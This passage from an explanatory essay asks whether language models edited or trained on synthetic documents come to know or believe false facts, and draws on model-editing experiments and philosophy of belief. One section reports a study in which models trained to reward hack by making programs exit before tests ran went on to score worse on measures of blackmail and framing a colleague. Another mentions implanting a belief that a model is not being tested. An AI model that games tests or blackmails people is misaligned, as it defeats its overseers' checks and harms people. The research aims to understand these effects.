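The tag is part of the model's input, but the model is never trained to predict it, so it can learn to bring up the topic after the tag rather than everywhere. Without the tag and the web pages, trained models raised the implanted topic where it didn't belong. In one example, a model answered a question about careers in healthcare policy by discussing a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the subject of the implanted fact.

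Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were only paraphrases of the description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers about the fact itself but greatly improved its use of the fact elsewhere. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on extra rewordings made overfitting worse, while training on other facts about the subject helped. Realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents mattered much less than variety.

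### Ovens, traders and bakery budgets

The researchers tested generality with practical tasks, questions about causal implications, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of guessed quantities. One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For this fact, a practical task might be to write code for a smart oven. A question about causal implications might concern safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning baking temperatures. A Fermi estimate might be of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

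Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one. If *F* answers fit the false version and *T* fit the true one, then

belief rate = *F* / (*F* + *T*).

Ambiguous answers don't count at all, so a high rate can come from a small share of the answers.

Prompted models and document-trained models both used the implanted facts in all three tests, though much less reliably in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. An implanted fact could also affect answers to distantly related questions. The inverse cube law, for example, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The document-trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their documents were in English.

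AlphaEdit mostly failed, partly because it links a subject to an object and these facts are whole stories. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a sentence with enough context to do so adds noise to the internal key that the edit depends on. Slocum and colleagues tried many more edits per claim without consistent gains.

The published answers to one Fermi question show what this test measures. The question was how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. All three models had the Fibonacci fact:

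| Method | Programmes | Students in each | Tuition per student | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
| Prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The prompted model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes, and the AlphaEdit model didn't mention it, yet their estimates are almost the same. The judge was instructed to look for specific false details, so a model could score by mentioning the effect even if it didn't change the model's estimate. Three answers are too few to show how often this happened. A better test would compare many estimates from each model with and without the implanted fact, and check whether they changed in the right direction.

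The questions about causal implications raise a similar worry. The judge normally counted an answer that mentioned none of the false details as fitting the true world, so a model that raised the topic too readily would score higher. We saw an extreme form of this fault when ROME's edits to GPT-J made "Steve Jobs" the answer to questions about dates. It probably isn't the main reason for the belief rates here, since the tag and the web pages made the models much less likely to raise the topic unprompted but barely changed those rates. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the unedited one.

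### Warnings, critique and debate

The prompted models and the document-trained ones differed in robustness. One test began with a warning, "You were just finetuned on something false", and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find what was false in a text that contained the implanted fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

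Slocum and colleagues found that the warning lowered belief only slightly in document-trained models but substantially in prompted ones. After the warning, a model trained on documents about Kansas still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly said that voters had rejected it. Debate and critique had similar effects, except that document-trained models also gave up many of the egregious facts.

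Longer reasoning had little effect on belief in implanted facts. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and used four methods to encourage longer reasoning, such as prescribing up to 30 steps or forcing an exact number of tokens. Each time, they also told the model to look for contradictions and to question how reliable its knowledge was. None of the methods consistently reduced belief, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning at most about 10% of the time. For the cake fact, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

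Gao and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in the same model, which did much worse with false facts, some of them absurd, when it reasoned in writing. The difference may be due to Slocum and colleagues' documents, which gave the model reasons to accept a falsehood, including invented research and explanations of how it could be true, though the training methods differed in other ways too. Slocum and colleagues also tested only short reasoning, stopping at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself. They suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe.

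### What the probes could tell apart

For the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. If **h** is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at the last token of a statement, the probe calculates

P(true | **h**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)),

and training chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* to separate true statements from false ones. The researchers trained the standard version on 200 statements that assigned real things to the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company. Then they applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false.

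Most facts passed, except the most egregious ones, whether the model got them from documents or from a prompt. This is striking for the prompted facts, because prompting did not change the model's weights.

A second, adversarial version of the test was harder because the probe's training data included implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics for which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included the true implants so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

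This probe separated most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. Among the facts from documents, it missed all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five shortly before it. When the researchers removed the true implants from the probe's training, it caught more of the earlier events but still missed some of them and all of the later ones.

In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Slocum and colleagues treat an accurate probe as a sign that the model "knows" which implanted facts are really false. They are more careful in the paper, where they warn that a model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. They analysed a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable features. Some features responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to how conventional something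 was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have picked up on surprise. Surprise is compatible with belief, since many people find it surprising that platypuses lay eggs and still believe it. Another feature, which responded to hypothetical scenarios, is harder to reconcile with belief, because it suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts as mere suppositions.

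The facts the probe missed don't prove much either. If an event happened after the model's training data ended, the model has no memory that contradicts the false version, so there may be no sign of disbelief for a probe to find. The three earlier events are more informative because the training data contradicted the false versions.

### Using a fact without believing it

The prompted model is a problem for the view that knowing a fact means generalising from it, because it seemed to generalise from a false fact without believing it. It used the fact in practical tasks, inferences and estimates, and a standard probe even classified the fact as true. But a warning was often enough to make the model give the true answer, which had been in its weights all along.

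Cohen and colleagues' "Imagine that" prompts make it even harder to equate generalising with knowing, because models given these prompts drew the consequences of a new fact better than models changed by the editing methods. If generalising were the same as knowing, telling a model to imagine a fact would give it more knowledge than editing the fact into it.

A defender could count a warning or contradiction as another context, so that a model that drops the fact when challenged hasn't generalised across contexts. That is consistent, but it changes the claim considerably, because it adds a test of whether the model keeps the fact to the rewordings and ripple effects that test what the model does with it. A definition that includes both kinds of test must specify which challenges a knower should resist.

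It's also possible that the warning measures obedience. The prompted model received the false fact as an instruction, and it could drop the fact just because "answer according to what you actually believe" is a newer instruction that seems to cancel it. High-stakes situations are a better test because they include no instruction to doubt anything. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained one.

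Research on models' descriptions of themselves gives further evidence that prompted and trained beliefs generalise differently. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model only on reactions that expressed one belief about itself, such as being incapable. On a questionnaire about other topics, including how it copes and what it remembers, the trained model chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

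Wu and colleagues checked whether the models were just choosing replies that resembled the training text. The effect of the trained belief remained after they controlled for similarity. When they instead put the belief in a prompt, as a description of a character, the same control reduced the estimated effect from 0.28 to 0.02. This suggests that some apparent generalisation from a prompt is a match between texts, although choosing a reply about coping is very different from believing a fact about Kansas.

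### Gravity in homework and on reflection

Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour in one task but not another, as it did for the model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In Newton's law, the force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r². The documents replaced r² with r³, so doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used the false formula to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that stated the inverse cube law, it identified the law as false.

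A person can use a formula and call it false without contradiction. An engineer designing a bridge uses Newton's law but will agree, if asked, that Einstein's theory is more accurate. The engineer can explain why Newton's law is good enough for bridges, though, and nobody could defend an inverse cube law that way. A closer comparison might be a student who has practised a wrong formula until it comes automatically but spots the mistake in somebody else's homework. We would probably say that the student knows the right law and has a bad habit.

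The critique test has its own bias because it tells the model that something in the text is false. Given the same kind of instruction, the Kansas model made a muddled objection to a detail about a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. So the instruction can make a model object to a text it would otherwise accept. This makes the gravity result more telling, since the model rejected the central claim when it could have objected to a detail. I would still want to see how often an unedited model rejects the inverse *square* law when told that a text contains an error.

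Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed models full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. For egregious facts, document-trained models didn't favour the false world. The models seem to use the implanted law by default but rely on their older knowledge when they compare the two.

"Depth" is a slightly misleading word for results like these because it suggests a single scale. The gravity model applies its false law widely but rejects it on reflection. Another model might consistently defend a fact when challenged without ever using it in a task. Slocum and colleagues sensibly report the parts of depth separately, but anyone who uses belief depth to define knowing has to decide how much each part counts.

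### When holding on is a fault

A person who knows something should resist bad arguments against it but give it up when the contrary evidence is good enough. Robustness tests reward only the resistance, so a model that ignored everything it was told would get full marks.

In the published Kansas debate, the document-trained model kept to its answer, which looks reasonable. The opponent kept insisting that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow for such an immediate legal change, but that isn't evidence that the amendment failed, and the opponent never gave the real result. The prompted model heard no good reason to change its mind either, yet it ended by apologising for its "problematic" account. This left it closer to the truth, but probably because it gives in easily.

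The warning is different because it was accurate. The researchers had trained the model on something false. Someone who learned from a reliable source that one of their memories was planted should become less sure of it, even if they had nothing to replace it with. The best reply would be something like "I remember the amendment passing, but I may be wrong." The judge would probably mark that reply as ambiguous and the score would leave it out, so the most sensible response would earn no credit.

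Suppose *K*(weak) is the share of conversations in which a model keeps its answer after a poor argument, and *K*(strong) is the share in which it keeps it after good contrary evidence. A fairer measure than either would be

responsiveness = *K*(weak) − *K*(strong).

A hypothetical model that keeps its answer 95% of the time, whatever anyone tells it, would score 0, while one that keeps it 90% of the time after poor arguments but only 20% of the time after good evidence would score 0.7. Slocum and colleagues didn't calculate this score, but some of their experiments are relevant to it. The document-trained models rarely changed their answers when told that an implanted fact conflicted with other things known about the world, and tended to reply that the matter required "a nuanced understanding". Detailed contrary evidence had much more effect, especially when it seemed to come from a web search.

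When a simulated web search returned the *false* description to an unedited model, that model also changed its answers, and for most kinds of fact it changed them about as much as the document-trained models did. Document-trained models thus treat an implanted fact much as ordinary models treat a fact they learned in the usual way. This counts in favour of the implanted facts by the comparative standard, but both kinds of model may be poor judges of evidence.

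How the models acquired these beliefs is more troubling. In one experiment, the researchers put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Training the model on conversations in which it had been told to pretend the claims were true prevented the belief from forming. We would consider a person gullible if they read 40,000 articles labelled as fake and came away believing them, however firmly they defended the belief afterwards.

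Robustness makes more sense as a criterion given how researchers want to use implanted beliefs. A safety researcher might want a model to believe that nobody is testing it, in order to see how it behaves, and such a belief is useless if the model drops it at the first doubt. Robustness is useful here even when the model is unreasonable to keep the belief, but that doesn't make it a sign that the model knows something.

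### Documents and later learning

In 2026, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reported that beliefs learned from synthetic documents are less dependable than these results suggest. Training models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes they expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not their behaviour in practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. This conflicts with the broad generalisation that Slocum and colleagues found, perhaps because an attitude to farming affects fewer decisions than a belief about oven temperature does.

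Training on documents about one fact can also damage a model's sense of what is real. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. They took the average probability of "real" for 24 real things and subtracted the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, while their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Some of their belief may therefore come from a general readiness to accept that things exist, which neither generality nor robustness would reveal. (A single model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe whatever fact its prompt contained kept the distinction better, but held its facts less firmly when users pushed back.)

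*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) is the most direct challenge to belief depth. It studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. Models that learn to do this in training often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Earlier researchers had found that a training prompt describing the hacking as acceptable prevents the misbehaviour from spreading. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted before training would do the same.

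Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses, then tested for this belief with a version of Slocum and colleagues' methods. The trained model expressed the belief much more often than the original model when asked directly, in related tasks, and under criticism and debate. It also judged its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests until it hacked nearly every time.

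The documents did not stop the misbehaviour from spreading. On an average of ten measures, including blackmail and framing a colleague, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse. Runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A prompt saying that hacking was acceptable kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Documents had produced firmer belief than prompts in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but here only the prompt shaped what the model learned next.

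Documents don't always fail in this way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the values their developers wanted them to have. Two models given identical further training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents had been used. Jose and Stastny also steered later learning with documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

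One could object that this link isn't a belief. Someone who knows that a spider is harmless may still flinch at it. Similarly, a model might sincerely believe that reward hacking is acceptable while training on it still brings out other bad behaviour. The objection would be stronger if the sentence in the prompt had also failed to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Because it succeeded, we would expect a belief with the same content to have had at least some effect in that direction, but the documents had the opposite effect.

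## Whether behaviour alone can separate knowing from reciting

Each new kind of test has exposed failures in edited models that passed the older ones, which leaves open whether knowing a fact requires a wider range of correct behaviour or something besides behaviour. Experiments can't settle this, because every experiment uses a finite list of questions. Philosophers debated the same question about people long before anyone edited a language model, and they could at least imagine a machine that answers every question well and ask whether it knows anything.

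### The parrot and the skater

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) described a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. He also described two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by working it out and the other by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle looked for the difference between knowing and reciting in what else the speaker can and would do, whereas many philosophers would have looked for it in a hidden mental act behind the words.

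He treated belief and knowledge as dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways if certain circumstances arise. Glass is brittle even if nobody ever hits it, because it would shatter if someone did. Brittleness shows itself in only one way, whereas a belief does so in indefinitely many. People who believe that the earth is round infer, imagine, say and do all sorts of things as a result, but they needn't repeat the sentence to themselves. A skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold, but stays near the edge and calls the children away from the middle, doubts that it will.

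By this standard, Meng and colleagues' late-attention edit produced something like a parrot, and a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but gives tourists directions to Paris is like the skater. Ryle also anticipated the ripple-effect tests. He wouldn't accept that a student who could only recite a scientific law had learned it, since knowing a law includes being ready to draw conclusions from it and use it to explain things.

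Ryle thought that knowing and believing are both dispositions, but that knowing something is a capacity to get it right, while believing it is a tendency to act and react in certain ways. That is why we ask *how* someone knows but *why* someone believes, and why a belief can be obstinate or wavering but knowledge can't. Most edited facts are false, so "believe" is usually the better word for what an edit might achieve.

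The distinction also affects how to read a score. For Ryle, a person with a capacity succeeds "reasonably often even without the aid of luck", so one right answer in 50 attempts would hardly be enough. But he didn't expect perfection. We still say that someone knows French even if they can't follow it when drunk or panicking, or can't translate a highly technical treatise. He thought "knows French" was a vague expression and didn't consider that a fault.

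### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, developed Ryle's view using the example of the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls a stereotype. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Some are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised on finding the fridge empty. On his account, a person believes something if they match its stereotype closely enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

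Someone who has only some of the dispositions may be in between believing and not believing. This seems to describe Slocum and colleagues' model well, since it solved problems with an inverse cube law of gravity but rejected the law when asked to criticise a text. There may be no further fact about whether it really believed the law. The account also makes belief doubtful in any language model, edited or not, because a model without conscious experience would lack part of every stereotype.

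People can fail to act on a belief and still hold it. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may deny having any when a thirsty guest arrives, but he still believes it's there. Schwitzgebel suggests that we excuse failures like this when we expect them to stay within a narrow range of circumstances. He doesn't think this gives an exact rule, but it helps with edited models. If a model names the right scientist and then can't stop repeating the name, we can describe the fault without mentioning the fact. But when a model gives "Steve Jobs" as the year Microsoft was founded, we should expect the fault to affect its answers to many other questions about Microsoft.

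### Belief as a useful prediction

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that we predict what people will do by working out what they ought to believe and want, given their situation, and assuming that they will act sensibly. If this method reliably predicts what a system does, then on his view the system has those beliefs, because a belief is a pattern in behaviour that makes such predictions possible. Dennett had earlier given the example of a chess-program designer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a true and useful description of how the rival program played, even though it was not written in any line of its code.

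Belief and mere association predict different behaviour in an edited model. If GPT-J believes that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, it should answer "Steve Jobs" when asked who founded the company and give a date when asked when it was founded. If the edit has only tied one name to the other, GPT-J should tend to write "Steve Jobs" in both cases. The second hypothesis better predicts how it behaved after ROME's edits. Comparing predictions in this way can also separate belief from pretence without looking inside the model. If Slocum and colleagues' prompted model was only pretending to believe a false fact because of its instructions, we would expect it to drop that fact after a warning, as it often did.

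*Superficialism about Belief* groups Dennett's view with Schwitzgebel's own because neither makes belief depend on what is inside the believer. On a view like Dennett's, a figure made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who did. No such figure could exist, but the example is about what "believe" means. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel imagines aliens whose behaviour and experience match ours but whose internal workings are very different. It would be odd to deny that they have beliefs just because they are built differently.

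Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts such views with "deep" ones, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern. The example of the aliens suggests that a deep view is too restrictive. The superficial views seem too permissive when applied to a different imaginary machine.

### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. His argument has five steps:

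1. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, because the language has a finite number of words and a typist has a limited speed.
2. A large and patient team could, in principle, list every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could hold this list. After each remark, it would find a listed conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and print the next line.
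4. The machine would then be able to reply sensibly to anything that anyone typed in the hour.
5. The machine has no intelligence of its own. It has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster".

So replying sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies. If the machine has no thoughts, it presumably doesn't know any facts either, even though it would pass every test of rewording, negation and inference that fits into an hour. It would even seem to learn during the conversation, because the team would have listed replies that take account of earlier remarks.

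Anyone who equates understanding with behaving this way will reject step 5. Block replies with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays superbly, but once we learn his method we stop crediting him with the moves. So we already accept, in our ordinary idea of intelligence, that good performance can mislead. Block grants that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be as intelligent as humans, and claims only that some mechanisms are too simple for intelligence.

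Schwitzgebel can agree that the machine lacks beliefs, since his account also requires experience and the machine presumably has none. Anyone who defines knowing by behaviour alone cannot appeal to that missing experience.

### How large the table would be

An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, and a table with one entry for every string of 20 tokens:

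50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³, or about 10⁹⁴ entries.

The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms by common estimates, so even with one entry per atom, the table would need the atoms of about a hundred trillion universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, though, so a clever team could leave them out. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. At 100 bytes per entry, a table of answers to 10¹⁵ single questions would need 100 petabytes, which is enormous but possible. A table covering whole conversations would be far too large to store, because two such sentences in a row give 10³⁰ combinations and the hundred or so in an hour give 10¹⁵⁰⁰. So the argument from size is a much stronger defence of a test if the tester asks follow-up questions.

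Block replies that his machine only has to be conceivable, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence *is*. The same goes for the strict claim that knowing is generalising. If the two were the same, no machine, even an imaginary one, could generalise perfectly and know nothing.

Dennett, responding to an early version of the paper, proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without relying on a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this added condition gives up the behavioural view, because it restricts how the machine produces its replies. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, humans might not, since our own methods may work only because our problems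 are short.

Block is right that this is a concession, but it's a small one for anyone studying real models. We can tell that GPT-2 XL isn't a huge table of replies without knowing how it works. Its 1.5 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, and even the 100-petabyte table is more than ten million times larger. If a model of that size answered an open range of questions well, it would have to be using a more compact method than looking up whole questions. In the terms used earlier, the table adds almost nothing to P(pass | does not know) for such a test. It refutes the identity claim but barely weakens the claim that generalisation is evidence of knowing.

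The standard tests, however, use a limited set of prompts. CounterFact's three scores use fewer than 300,000 in total, so a table with an answer to every prompt would fit on a phone.

Block also considers a more realistic danger, a small table combined with some tricks. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. An edit that makes a model produce "Steve Jobs" whenever "Microsoft" appears is much closer to Weizenbaum's program than to Block's machine, and a few unexpected questions are enough to expose it.

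### One answer per fact

A harder case is a program with a much smaller table, which has one row for each subject and relation, such as "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris". A competent parser works out which row a question is about, reads the entry and writes a suitable answer. The parser also lets the program handle rewordings, "not" and true-or-false questions. The program can answer reversed questions by searching the last column, and simple multi-step questions by looking up two rows in turn.

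The program doesn't seem to be reciting, since it doesn't reproduce fixed sentences and nobody wrote its answers in advance. But we don't say that a telephone directory knows anyone's number, and adding a parser doesn't obviously change that.

People may store simple facts in much the same way. Someone who knows that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603 probably didn't work it out. They understand what queens, deaths and years are, and they remember the date. The date itself has no deeper structure to understand, so it's hard to see why a single stored entry wouldn't be enough to count as knowing it.

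Someone who knows where the Eiffel Tower is can use this fact in many ways, such as planning a holiday, guessing how long a train journey will take, or noticing that a film has put the tower in the wrong city. The program can only use it to answer quiz questions, like Ryle's student who can recite a law but can't apply it. If a planner, a map-drawing program and a fact-checker all consulted the same row, it would be hard to say what further ability is needed to know such a simple fact.

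A ROME edit is close to changing one row in a table, which alone is not evidence for or against knowing. Knowing depends mainly on how much of the network can use the new entry. ROME's results suggest that the network can often use it to handle rewordings, but mostly can't use it to answer reversed or multi-step questions.

The small table also shows that an editing experiment gives us more than a record of behaviour. To move the tower in Block's machine, the programmers would have to rewrite every stored conversation that depends on its location. In the small table, they would change one row, and every answer that uses the row would change too. So when an edit made with one sentence also changes the answers to many other sentences, we learn that those answers share a source. Block's machine could give the same answers as the edited model, but a single small change to the machine wouldn't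 change all of them.

### Knowledge that doesn't show

Behaviour can also fail to reveal knowledge that a person has. Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* retells the best-known case, which comes from a 1966 paper by Colin Radford. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely says that he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and feels fairly sure that his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. He then supposes he picked up the date on a Shakespeare course.

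Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it. Luck is unlikely to explain his results on the whole quiz. If Jean had a one-in-twenty chance of guessing each answer, he would get at least five right only about once in 16,000 quizzes. It takes several answers to tell knowledge from luck, just as it takes several shots to tell whether Ryle's marksman is skilled, since he might hit one bull's eye by chance.

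Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave students a clearer version. Kate has studied the year of Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend hours earlier, but she panics when the teacher says one minute is left. She cannot recall the date and writes "1603", thinking it's a guess. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she *believed* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 37% said yes. In another story, Ben reads that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it the next morning. Two-thirds said he knew it was closed, and half said he believed it.

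Most philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also believes it, and they have ways to resist these cases. Ambardekar reports Jonathan Schaffer and David Rose's reply that Kate does believe the date, in the sense that stored information guides what she writes even though she isn't aware of it. Whether or not she believes the date, she knows it, and a strict enough test would miss this. Calderon and colleagues' definition requires a correct answer more than half the time, and if Kate had to answer eight times under the same pressure, she might well not write "1603" that often.

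A person who can't speak or move may give no answers at all, and a spy may give only wrong ones. Block suggests that a behaviourist (someone who defines mental states by behaviour) can deal with such people by referring to capacities instead of dispositions. If *i* is an input, *o* an output and *s* an internal state, then roughly:

- a disposition means that if *i* happens, the system produces *o*;
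- a capacity means that if the system is in state *s* and *i* happens, it produces *o*.

The paralysed person would answer if their muscles worked, and the spy would answer if they wanted to be honest. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models would often give the true answer if they weren't following an instruction to accept a false one.

This defence needs a limit on which changes of state we may imagine. Block points out that Jimmy Carter could have borne children if surgeons had given him a womb, but it doesn't follow that he had the capacity to do so. Similarly, almost any model could say that the tower is in Rome after enough training on that sentence. Further training that only stops a model from refusing to answer may reveal what it already knew, but if the training includes the answer, the model may have learned it there. We can usually tell which happened if we know what the training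 contained, but not from the model's answers alone.

### No belief acts alone

In the 1950s, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised the more general objection that we can't say what someone with a given belief or desire will do without mentioning their other beliefs and desires. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice cream as being disposed to take one when somebody offers it. But a person who wants one will take it only if they realise that it's ice cream and have no stronger reason to refuse, such as not wanting to owe a favour.

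No task therefore tests an edited model's new fact on its own. A model that believes the tower is in Rome will recommend a flight there only if it is trying to help, thinks the user wants to see the tower and doesn't suspect a trick. If it recommends Paris instead, it may lack the belief, or one of these other conditions may not hold. Dennett's approach handles this problem better than a list of dispositions for each belief would, because it attributes a whole set of beliefs and desires at once and judges the set by how well it predicts behaviour. However, two different sets may predict the same behaviour equally well.

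Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others could pretend to be in pain without ever giving themselves away. Similarly, an actor could answer every question as if he thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, without believing it. So for a false fact, an actor who never breaks character is enough to show that behaviour doesn't guarantee belief, and we don't need Block's enormous machine.

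It is harder to pretend to know something true than something false. An actor who plays a historian and always gives the right date for Elizabeth's death must get the date from somewhere, and if the actor remembers it from a reliable book, the actor knows it. Researchers who edit false facts into models have therefore chosen the case in which pretending to know is hardest to tell apart from knowing.

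### Two gaps

These arguments concern two gaps that are easy to confuse. The first is between passing a finite test and having the full disposition, which would include answering well on every question not in the test. The second is between having the full disposition and knowing.

More and better questions narrow the gap between test and disposition. If a model fails a share *f* of all suitable questions, it passes *n* questions picked at random with probability

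(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A model that fails half of all rewordings of a fact would have a one-in-four chance of passing both of CounterFact's rewordings. A researcher would need to ask 29 questions about the same fact to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model that fails one question in ten. Averages over thousands of edits can therefore describe a method quite accurately but provide little evidence about whether a particular model has learned a particular fact. These calculations also assume that the questions are chosen at random from everything people might ask, and prompts written from a few templates are far from a random sample.

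Nearly all the failures that researchers have found in edited models show that a behavioural test was too narrow. Some shortcuts passed the paraphrase test but failed on negation or on questions about dates. Researchers found this by testing more behaviour, so the failures aren't evidence that a model could have the full behavioural disposition without knowing the fact.

Asking more questions can't separate knowing a fact from being disposed to state it, because Block's machine and the perfect actor would answer those questions too. Knowing and disposition also differ in Kate and the spy, who know something without being disposed to say it. Test scores, whether high or low, can't be evidence for or against the claim that a model with every relevant disposition would know the fact.

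### One concept per test

A researcher could avoid the second gap by saying that "knows" just means passing the test. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended this kind of definition in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), arguing that a concept is the same thing as the set of operations we use to measure it. On this view, length is whatever we find by laying rulers end to end. Astronomers can't do this with the distance to a star, so they use angles and light instead. Bridgman accepted that, strictly speaking, they measure a different concept, which ought to have a different name.

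On Bridgman's view, model editing would have one kind of knowing for CounterFact, another for true-or-false questions and a third for free writing, but nobody in the field talks that way. When Yang and colleagues found that edited models did far worse under stricter scoring, they took the older scores to be misleadingly high. Bridgman's view rules that out, since each procedure was right about its own concept. Block objects similarly to defining intelligence by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed replies. That definition makes the test infallible, so we could never ask whether a machine had passed by accident.

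The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described an alternative in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists often want to measure something, such as anxiety, for which no single test is definitive. Cronbach and Meehl called such a thing a construct and treated each test as a fallible measure of it. Researchers use a theory to predict how the construct should relate to behaviour, to other constructs and to the results of different tests. If the predictions hold, confidence in both the test and the theory grows. If they fail, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or there may be no single thing to measure.

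Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply much the same idea to uncertain judgements, such as whether a patient may have chronic kidney disease. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three subject areas, using 16 different prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*,

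logit P(yes | *z*) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ · logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The constants *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ allow some prompts to produce "yes" more readily than others, or to track the hidden number more closely.

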